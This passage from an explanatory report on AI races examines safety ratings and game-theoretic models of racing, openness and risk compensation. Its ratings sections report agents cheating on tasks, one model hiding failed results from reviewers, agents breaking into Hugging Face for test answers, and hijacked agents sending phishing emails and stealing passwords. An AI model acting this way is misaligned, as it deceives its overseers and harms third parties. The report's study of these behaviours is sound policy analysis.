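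The publisher's campaigning also complicates the incentive. In November, four months after its index ranked Anthropic first, the Future of Life Institute promoted a statement calling for limits on the company's political influence. The institute can consistently rank a company first and still consider it reckless. But developers may doubt that working hard for a better grade will earn them much credit from the institute.

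### Gray Swan's tracker

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* is closer to a crash test, because it measures what models do. The security company launched it on 1 December 2026 with 17 sets of tests and reports on 78 named models. Gray Swan keeps the test questions private so that developers can't train models on the answers.

One test measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. Rates ranged from 0.8% of runs for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026). Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 both cheated in 4.1% of runs, and xAI's Grok 4.7 in 50.9%. Google's newer Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0%, so buyers would learn little about either Google model from a single grade for the company.

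The tracker also covers harm to third parties. Single attempts to get around the safeguards against biological misuse succeeded 2.9% of the time with Astra and 6.2% of the time with Gemini 4 Neon. A business customer is likely to care more about the cheating scores, since it would be paying for the faked work.

Gray Swan wants businesses to use the results when they judge the risk of adopting a model. The tracker is four days old, too new to have changed much, but an earlier comparison offers a hint. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reported that AISI tested five models on hacking tasks in July and all of them cheated. The three OpenAI models tried to cheat in 11.4% to 14.1% of runs and the two Anthropic models in 7.8% and 9.1%, according to *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026). By December OpenAI had the four best scores on Gray Swan's test.

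These results are consistent with publication having shamed OpenAI into improving, but they don't show that it did. The two organisations tested different models on different tasks, so the order might have been different even if nobody had changed anything. OpenAI also had a more pressing reason to act in July, when its agents broke into Hugging Face while looking for the answers to a test. AISI's later evaluation found that Astra hid failed results from reviewers, which is hard to reconcile with a cheating rate below 1%.

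### CAISI on DeepSeek

In September 2025, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* compared three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four from OpenAI and Anthropic. In simulated tests, agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely as those built on leading American models to obey malicious instructions that diverted them from their task. Some sent phishing emails or stole passwords. When testers used a common technique for getting round safeguards, the same DeepSeek model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

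Businesses have strong reason to care about hijacked agents, so this is a good case for testing whether ratings affect which models customers choose, but the necessary evidence is missing. CAISI reported that downloads of DeepSeek models had risen by nearly 1,000% since January 2025, but most or all of that rise came before the evaluation, so it can't be used to judge how customers reacted. The letter from Senator Budd's office included no figures on how many businesses had avoided DeepSeek because of such findings.

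CAISI's May 2026 evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro gives results for capability and cost but not for security, so it doesn't show whether DeepSeek fixed the problems or whether a stranger could still hijack the model. It did find that the model was cheaper than a similar American one on five of seven tests, which would give customers a reason to buy it.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick may also have made the 2025 evaluation less persuasive by using it to announce that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI was dangerous. The test results may be sound, but a buyer outside the United States could reasonably suspect that they were part of a sales pitch for American AI.

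None of the three publishers identifies a developer that lost customers or held back a model because of a poor score, though each would benefit from publicizing such a case. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* is unlikely to have had that effect because it doesn't name the models. The evidence for a race to the top in frontier AI is therefore mostly Amodei's testimony and what happened with simpler products.

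### An experiment with publication

Testing organisations could find out more by choosing at random which results to publish. Suppose AISI or Gray Swan tested nine developers' models for ten hazards, which gives 90 results. The tester would send each developer all ten results for its models, so that no dangerous flaw went unreported. It would publish five of the ten under the developer's name and keep the other five private for a year. For each hazard, the results would be public for about half the developers.

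After six months, the testers would test each developer's newest model with fresh tasks. If the success rate of attacks had fallen from 20% to 8% on the published hazards and to 14% on the private ones, publication would account for about 6 points of the improvement. Because the comparison is within each company, a new law or a general improvement in safety methods should affect published and private hazards equally. The estimate would probably be too low, since fixing one hazard often helps with another. The testers would also need some hazards they had never disclosed to anyone, to check whether developers were making their models safer or just better at the tests.

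Half the hazards should be ones that hurt customers, such as cheating and hijacking, and half should be ones that hurt outsiders, such as help with biological weapons. If publication reduced only the hazards to customers, that would be strong evidence that market pressure can't be relied on to protect the public.

A second experiment could measure how much safety ratings affect what customers buy. A cloud company that sells access to many models could show safety scores beside the prices to a random half of its business customers, then compare which models the two halves bought. Effects on release dates would be harder to study, because nine developers are too few to reveal a small average delay. Researchers would have to look at individual cases, such as a developer deciding whether to launch its next model when it knew a bad result was about to become public.

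## Do safety research and public information make a race less dangerous?

Rival developers also read published safety research and test results, and they may respond by taking more care, catching up or taking bigger risks. Researchers have used mathematical models of technology races to work out when each response is likely. In the two-company payoff table described earlier, companies could only be careful or hurried, but in most of these models, companies or states choose how careful to be, and what they know about each other can vary. The models give different results on whether research and openness help, mostly because they start from different assumptions.

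### The basic model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is c − s, so each unit of safety lowers its score by one. The team with the highest score wins. Its AI then works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

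A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values another team's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between the teams. A team doesn't mind who wins when e is 0, and thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster when e is 1.

Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by a gap of Δ. Let s be the leader's safety level and e the level of hostility between the teams. If the rival lets the leader win, its expected payoff is s(1 − e). To overtake, it must cut its own safety to just below s − Δ, which gives it an expected payoff of about s − Δ. The rival will accept second place only if s(1 − e) is at least s − Δ, so the leader can't raise its safety level above Δ/e without giving the rival a reason to overtake. This limit is lowest when the teams are close and hostile, which makes those races the most dangerous.

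For example, suppose the leader has a capability of 0.8, the rival has 0.6, and enmity is 1. If the rival takes no precautions, it scores 0.6. The leader can match that score with a safety level of 0.2, so if ties go to the leader, the probability of disaster is 0.8. The table adds two changes that research might bring.

| | Rival's capability | Cost of one unit of safety | Leader's safety level | Probability of disaster |
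|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the research | 0.6 | 1 | 0.2 | 80% |
| Research halves the cost of safety | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% |
| It also helps the rival catch up | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 90% |

Halving the cost of safety makes this race less dangerous as long as the leader keeps more than half its lead, which requires the rival to stay below 0.7.

The example is simpler than the original model, which has any number of teams, draws their capabilities at random and lets enmity vary. With enmity of 0.5, the leader could maintain twice as much safety in every row. Armstrong and colleagues assume that each unit of safety offsets one unit of a team's capability. Halving that amount has the same effect as doubling both teams' capabilities, because only the ratio between the two matters. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) interprets the model's capability scale in much the same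 way, as the difficulty of building AI relative to the difficulty of making it safe. No team in the original model catches up. The "information" in that model is knowledge of who is ahead, whereas the rival in the last row has learned how to build better AI.

### Why knowing more can be dangerous

Armstrong and colleagues compared teams that know nobody's capability (not even their own), teams that know only their own, and teams that know everyone's. In these formulas, n is the number of teams, and each team's capability is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and µ.

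| What each team knows | Winner's safety level | Probability of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | µ/(en) | 1 − µ/(en) |
| Only its own capability, c | c/(en − e + 1) | 1 − nµ/((n + 1)(en − e + 1)) |
| Everyone's capability | Δ/e | 1 − µ/(e(n + 1)) |

The top row comes from balancing what a team gains by cutting safety against what it loses. If a team cuts its safety by a tiny amount, ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning instead of losing is worth se to the team. But the cut also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the one in n races the team would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance when se/µ = 1/n, so s = µ/(en).

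Safety can't exceed 1, so the disaster formulas apply only while µ is below en, en − e + 1 and e respectively. Above those values, the risk is zero if teams know nothing and (en − e + 1)ⁿ/((n + 1)µⁿ) if they know only their own capability. If they know everyone's, it is 1 − µ/(e(n + 1)) + (µ − e)ⁿ⁺¹/(e(n + 1)µⁿ). For two teams, the formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

| Highest possible capability, µ | Enmity, e | Teams know nobody's capability | Teams know only their own | Teams know everyone's |
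|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 4 | 1 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

A race is safest when teams don't know their positions, because a team that cuts safety might be endangering a win it already had. Teams that know only their own capability take risks when they are weak, so a strong winner is safe. If all capabilities are public, even a strong leader takes risks when its rival is close. When capabilities range up to 4, two strong teams are much more likely to be close in capability than both teams are to be weak, and making capabilities public nearly triples the risk.

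The bottom row shows that openness can also help when teams are less hostile. Armstrong and colleagues doubted that outsiders could do much to control what teams know. They thought it would help more to build trust, merge teams and steer research towards kinds of AI where cutting corners brings little advantage.

### Adding luck

In the basic model, the highest score always wins, so a tiny cut in safety can decide a close race. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) drop that assumption in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, which models two states competing for a military technology. A state that leads by d, after subtracting what it gives up for safety, wins with probability 1/(1 + e^(−md)), where e is now the mathematical constant 2.718 and m is the "decisiveness" of the race. When m is 6, a lead of 0.1 gives a 65% chance of winning and one of 0.5 gives 95%.

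In the main example, where capabilities range from 0 to 1.44 and enmity is 0.9, public knowledge of capabilities is more dangerous than private knowledge only if decisiveness is above 6. In a less decisive race, a state gains little by cutting safety even when its rival is close, and a state that can see it is far behind has less reason to take risks.

Emery-Xu and colleagues give Cold War examples of both effects. In 1957 the Soviet Union boasted about long-range missiles it didn't have, and the United States, wrongly believing it was behind, quickly built up its own. By the time the Americans learned the truth in 1961, they had 40 such missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. Accurate public figures might have prevented that race. But the launch of Sputnik, the first satellite, gave the Americans accurate information about a close rival, and they sped up a programme that President Eisenhower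 had not treated as urgent. Emery-Xu and colleagues chose these cases to illustrate their model, so they can't show which effect is more common.

A race can also become more or less decisive. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium a bomb needed ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists were still publishing important results. By 1942 the American and British governments were much more confident that a bomb would work, and the work became faster and more secretive. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that a belief in fast, predictable progress is a sign that a race is highly decisive. By that measure, AI in 2026 looks quite decisive. But OpenAI and Anthropic both take in billions of dollars a quarter, so a company doesn't need to win outright to do well.

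In another version of the model, the loser's tests can also cause disasters. Each state's own care then protects it less, so it takes less care and the race becomes more dangerous. This version probably fits frontier AI better, because a developer's agents can break into other people's computers whether or not the developer is winning.

It is less clear whether a close race is more dangerous than one with a straggler. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) find in *Safety Not Guaranteed* that the answer depends on how hostile and how capable the straggler is. A moderately hostile straggler avoids risky technology unless it catches up, so the danger rises if it does. A very hostile straggler that isn't too far behind will use risky technology to try to get ahead, so the danger falls if it catches up.

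*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) provides a little evidence from human behaviour. People playing a simplified AI race chose unsafe development more often when they were behind, and they also responded to what their opponent had just done. The participants weren't running companies, but the result is a reason not to rely too much on the worked example, in which the race becomes more dangerous because the rival catches up.

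### Seeing whether a rival has slowed down

Companies that want to slow down together need to know both how strong their rivals are and what they are doing. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, model two companies that improve their technology at the same speed until each decides to stop for good. While either continues, a disaster could end both companies' profits.

Suppose another month of work would raise a company's future profits by 3% if its rival made no progress. If the month carries a 2% risk of disaster, the company continues whatever its rival does. If the risk is 4%, it would rather stop, provided its rival stops too. When each company can see immediately that the other has stopped, both stop by the time the risk exceeds the gain, because whoever stops first knows the other will follow.

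If news that a company has stopped travels slowly, that company may fall behind before its rival responds. Fudenberg and Koh show that both companies may then keep racing until disaster strikes, although each would have stopped if it could have seen the other do so. This is a strong argument for transparency, but if the companies only partly trust each other, faster detection also reduces what each loses by waiting for the other to stop first. More transparency can therefore remove the outcome in which both stop early, although that outcome returns once detection is fast enough.

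These results depend on companies seeing that a rival has stopped and knowing that the stop is permanent. Anthropic's delay to its next training run is temporary, and its rivals cannot easily check it. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) adds that companies have more capable models internally than in public. The longer rivals take to find out about those models, the larger the lead a company can build by breaking an agreement to slow down. Embedded evaluators could shorten that time by confirming whether a company had kept its promise, without telling competitors how its models work.

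Public information about unsafe conduct could also help by letting customers reject unsafe products. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) models companies that divide the market in proportion to their speed. A company that ignores safety works faster, but customers may find out and refuse its product. If ignoring safety made it three times as fast as a careful rival, it would get three quarters of the market instead of half if customers did not find out. A one-in-three chance of exposure would bring its expected share back to half. A higher chance could make care more profitable, but only if it were high enough to outweigh the cost of safety work and any prize for finishing first.

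This is the most encouraging model for a government that publishes test results, but it relies on customers completely abandoning an unsafe product. The evidence from AI companies so far doesn't show that they would.

### Warnings that speed up a rival

An announcement that warns rivals of a danger can also show them how far a developer has progressed. In April 2026 Anthropic warned that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found serious flaws in widely used software. Software makers learned that they had repairs to make, and other AI developers learned that Anthropic had a model good enough to find the flaws.

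*When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) models a company that finds verifiable evidence of a danger and decides whether to publish it. The warning makes rushing look riskier to a rival, but it is also a sign that the company is well ahead, which makes catching up look more valuable. If the second effect is stronger, the rival may speed up even though it believes the warning. Companies with the most valuable leads have the most to lose from this, so they stay silent more often.

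Paying companies to report dangers can therefore make their rivals speed up more often. Where a rival speeds up after some warnings but not others, doubling what a company gains from reporting doubles both the number of warnings and the chance that each one makes the rival speed up, so the rival speeds up four times as often. An official who checked only that the warnings were accurate and numerous would think the payments were working.

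Ding also finds that a company's warnings reduce the risk of an accident overall if lowering that risk is its only reward for reporting. The company would be harmed by an accident too, and by its rival's response to the warning, so it would speak only if the benefit of the repairs outweighed the harm from that response. If the company also receives outside rewards, its warnings may not reduce the risk, although a limited payment can still help if the company has little of its own at stake. Adding a confidential reporting channel can make each public warning less likely to speed up a rival.

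In Ding's model, a warning reveals nothing directly about capability, but Anthropic published benchmark results with its warning. Ding found no public record of whether that announcement changed OpenAI's release plans. But OpenAI has said that it began work on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous problem in the mathematics of fluids, within days of hearing rumours of a breakthrough elsewhere. This shows that a developer can change its plans quickly when it hears of progress, though a mathematics project is much less worrying than a rushed frontier model.

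Publicly naming dangerous models may help customers but make the race more dangerous, because competitors learn more about who is ahead. AISI's trends report doesn't name models, which is unhelpful to buyers but gives competitors less of this information.

### When safety research makes models more capable

In the worked example, research that made safety easier to achieve increased the danger because it helped the rival catch up. Critics of safety research often point to reinforcement learning from human feedback as a real example. People compare a model's answers, and training makes the model more likely to give the kind they prefer. Alignment researchers, including Paul Christiano, developed the method because good behaviour is often easier to recognise than to define.

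The method also made language models much easier to sell. In 2022 OpenAI reported that people preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those from the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters. OpenAI used the same method for ChatGPT later that year. ChatGPT's success brought money and competitors into the field, so this safety research probably sped up the race.

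The size of the effect is much harder to estimate. Customers want models that follow instructions, so developers would have looked for a way to build them even if no alignment researcher had worked on the problem. The method also made models less likely to give harmful answers, and a fair assessment has to count that benefit.

*Safetywashing* (2024) compared safety benchmarks with measures of general capability across dozens of models. On many safety benchmarks, more capable models, and those trained with more computing power, got better scores. A company could therefore present an ordinary improvement in capability as progress on safety. The researchers want the field to focus on goals it can measure separately from general capability.

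Such a correlation suggests that public money spent on raising those scores would add little, since developers would raise them anyway. It doesn't prove that safety research makes models more capable, because a more capable model may simply do better on the test. But government funding for better safeguards would probably bring improvements that greater capability alone wouldn't, because AISI found that more capable models were hardly better defended.

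Work on capability can help safety too. Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* argues that a developer benefits less from each further gain in capability, so a stronger developer will put more into safety. But rivals learn of its advances through products, new recruits, conversations and hacking, which weakens the effect, because if everyone advances together, nobody has a larger lead to use for safety.

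Faster progress also leaves less time for safety research. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that if capability advances twice as fast, researchers have half as long to use each generation of AI for safety work before a stronger one replaces it. A safety method that speeds up the race must improve safety enough to make up for the lost time.

### When safer models lead to bigger risks

Safety research can lead a developer to take more risks, even if it gives rivals no help. Economists call this risk compensation. For example, drivers with better brakes may drive faster and lose some of the protection.

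*Notes on risk compensation*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, explains how this could happen with a single AI developer. In its model, the chance of avoiding disaster is e^(−C/S), where S is the amount of safety research and C is the developer's ambition, meaning how capable its AI is and how widely people use it. The developer gets C + k if it avoids disaster and nothing otherwise, where k is the value of life without the AI. Its best choice is C = S − k, or zero if that is negative.

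The table uses this formula with k set at 1. It also assumes that ambition above 3 brings no further benefit.

| Safety research, S | Ambition the developer chooses, C | Chance of avoiding disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 100% |
| 2 | 1 | 61% |
| 4 | 3 | 47% |
| 8 | 3 | 69% |
| 30 | 3 | 90% |

At first, safety research makes disaster more likely, because the developer uses it to attempt things it would otherwise consider too dangerous. Once the developer has no reason to be more ambitious, further research makes its AI safer. The essay makes a similar point about aviation. If aeroplanes still crashed as often as the Wright brothers' prototypes, hardly anyone would fly and there would be fewer crashes. Once flying was common, though, further safety work made each flight much safer.

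Competition can make risk compensation stronger. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* explains a model of competing developers built by Robert Trager and four co-authors. In this model, competition can wipe out the whole benefit of a safety breakthrough if companies respond by building riskier systems to beat their rivals. If they are already building the most capable systems they can, they can't easily do this, and the breakthrough makes everyone safer.

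Safety research may therefore help most when companies are reckless, because careful companies have more room to become ambitious in response. In Trager's model, a breakthrough can increase the total risk, but Modeling Cooperation calls this "highly unlikely" in practice. It happens only if the breakthrough works equally well at every level of performance and a particular formula determines who wins. Companies can offset part of the breakthrough's benefit without those conditions.

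A commenter on the essay objected that AI developers weren't holding back much, so safety research couldn't tempt them to go further. The author agreed that this might be true at the time but expected it to change, and it has started to. Anthropic restricted access to Mythos Preview because of the danger, and by autumn 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic had each held back some training. A better safeguard might now persuade them to release a restricted model or resume training sooner. That could still be a good outcome, because people can't benefit from a model they can't use, but the public would gain less safety than the research seemed to offer.

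A limit on ambition would stop extra safety research from making disaster more likely. In the table, doubling safety research from 2 to 4 lowers the chance of avoiding disaster from 61% to 47%. If a rule held ambition at 1, the same research would raise the chance to 78%. Someone who believes strongly in risk compensation therefore has a reason to want binding limits as well as research grants. For races without a limit, the essay favours research that makes moderately capable systems safer without making the most dangerous ones more tempting.

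### Cheaper computing power

Governments can also give developers cheap computing power in the hope that they will use some of it for safety. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, ask when this would work. Their developers divide computing between performance, p, and safety, s, where s is the odds of avoiding a disaster:

- p = B × (computing spent on performance)^β
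- s = A × (computing spent on safety)^α × p^(−θ)

A and B measure how productive the developer is, α and β measure how well safety and performance respond to more computing, and θ measures how much harder safety becomes as performance improves. For identical developers, cheaper computing makes disaster less likely only if θ is below α/β.

Suppose α and β are both one half, so the threshold is 1, and the odds of avoiding disaster start at 4 to 1, an 80% chance. A developer that gets four times as much computing and divides it in the same proportions as before will double its performance. If θ is 0.5, the chance of avoiding disaster rises to 85%. If θ is 2, it falls to 67%, because the extra safety work doesn't offset the added danger of a more capable system.

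The effect of subsidising one developer depends on the size of the subsidy. A huge subsidy can make disaster extremely unlikely, because rivals can no longer compete and the favoured developer can afford to spend heavily on safety. A small one may do harm, even if the favoured developer is somewhat more careful than the others, because competitors may cut corners on safety to keep up. The result for huge subsidies assumes that the prize for winning is fixed. A developer that earns more from every gain in performance might keep pushing for better performance even with no close rival. Jensen and colleagues checked their claims by computer on many sets of figures but didn't prove them in general.

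Developers in this model may use subsidised computing however they like. A government has more control over what it gets if it gives credits to outside researchers or pays only for safety work. But a developer could still respond by moving its own computing from safety to performance.

The number of companies may matter as well. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, study companies racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at a wide range of mental work. They find that if total resources stay the same, having more companies shifts spending from safety to speed. Giving each company more resources makes AGI safer when it arrives if the number of companies is below a critical level, but more dangerous if it is above that level.

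Above the critical number, companies race even though they expect building AGI to leave them worse off. A catastrophe would hurt them whether or not they took part, so each may as well try to win. The University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* describes two ways to avoid this. A company that can convincingly commit to going slowly gives its rivals a reason to slow down too, and a public AI project that puts safety first could do the same.

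### What would decide between the models

Most of these models use invented values for the quantities that matter most. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), for example, states choose between a moratorium and a race with an assumed 15% risk of catastrophe. Better measurements would show which model to use for a particular policy.

For safety research, a government would need to know how much a new method reduces the work safety requires and how much it shrinks the leader's advantage. Suppose a published method cuts a developer's safety work from six weeks to three but also helps a rival narrow the gap between them from four months to one. The basic model predicts a more dangerous race, because the lead shrinks by three months and the safety work by only three weeks. Funders could estimate both changes by tracking how long safety work takes and how quickly competitors match new capabilities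 before and after a method comes out. They would have to allow for other reasons competitors were catching up.

Risk compensation, in which companies respond to better safeguards by taking more risks, depends on how much safety concerns are limiting their releases. Developers could record which model they plan to release, when, and which dangers might prevent it. If a safeguard improved and the plan stayed the same, the public would get the full safety benefit. If developers instead released earlier or chose a more powerful model, evaluators could estimate how much of that benefit was lost.

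Anyone considering cheap computing needs an estimate of θ. Jensen and colleagues cite a 2022 study as evidence that safety can keep up. In that study, helpful and harmless language models improved at similar rates as they got larger. Those models were much weaker than today's, and they couldn't work for hours by themselves. A better test would compare how much computing and staff time developers needed to make successive frontier models equally resistant to attack. AISI can measure the resistance, but only the developers know what resources they used.

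The value of publishing capabilities depends on how much more the winner of the race gains than its rivals, which sales figures would help researchers estimate. If a slightly better model takes nearly all the new business, rivals have a strong reason to cut corners when they learn that they are close, so openness is more dangerous than it would be if customers spread their spending among several developers. Sales figures wouldn't show how much is at stake for companies that expect one of them to reach superintelligence first and take everything, so researchers would also need to ask company leaders what they think a lead of a few months is worth.

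The most useful figure for an agreement to slow AI development is how long a company could break it before anyone noticed. Embedded evaluators could measure this by recording when a company starts using a new model internally and when its competitors first learn what the model can do.

They could also investigate whether warnings speed up rivals. An evaluator with access to OpenAI's planning documents could compare the company's training and release schedules from just before and just after Anthropic's warning in April 2026. A single case wouldn't show what usually happens, but it would be better evidence than the public record offers. The evaluator could report whether the plans had changed without revealing what they were.
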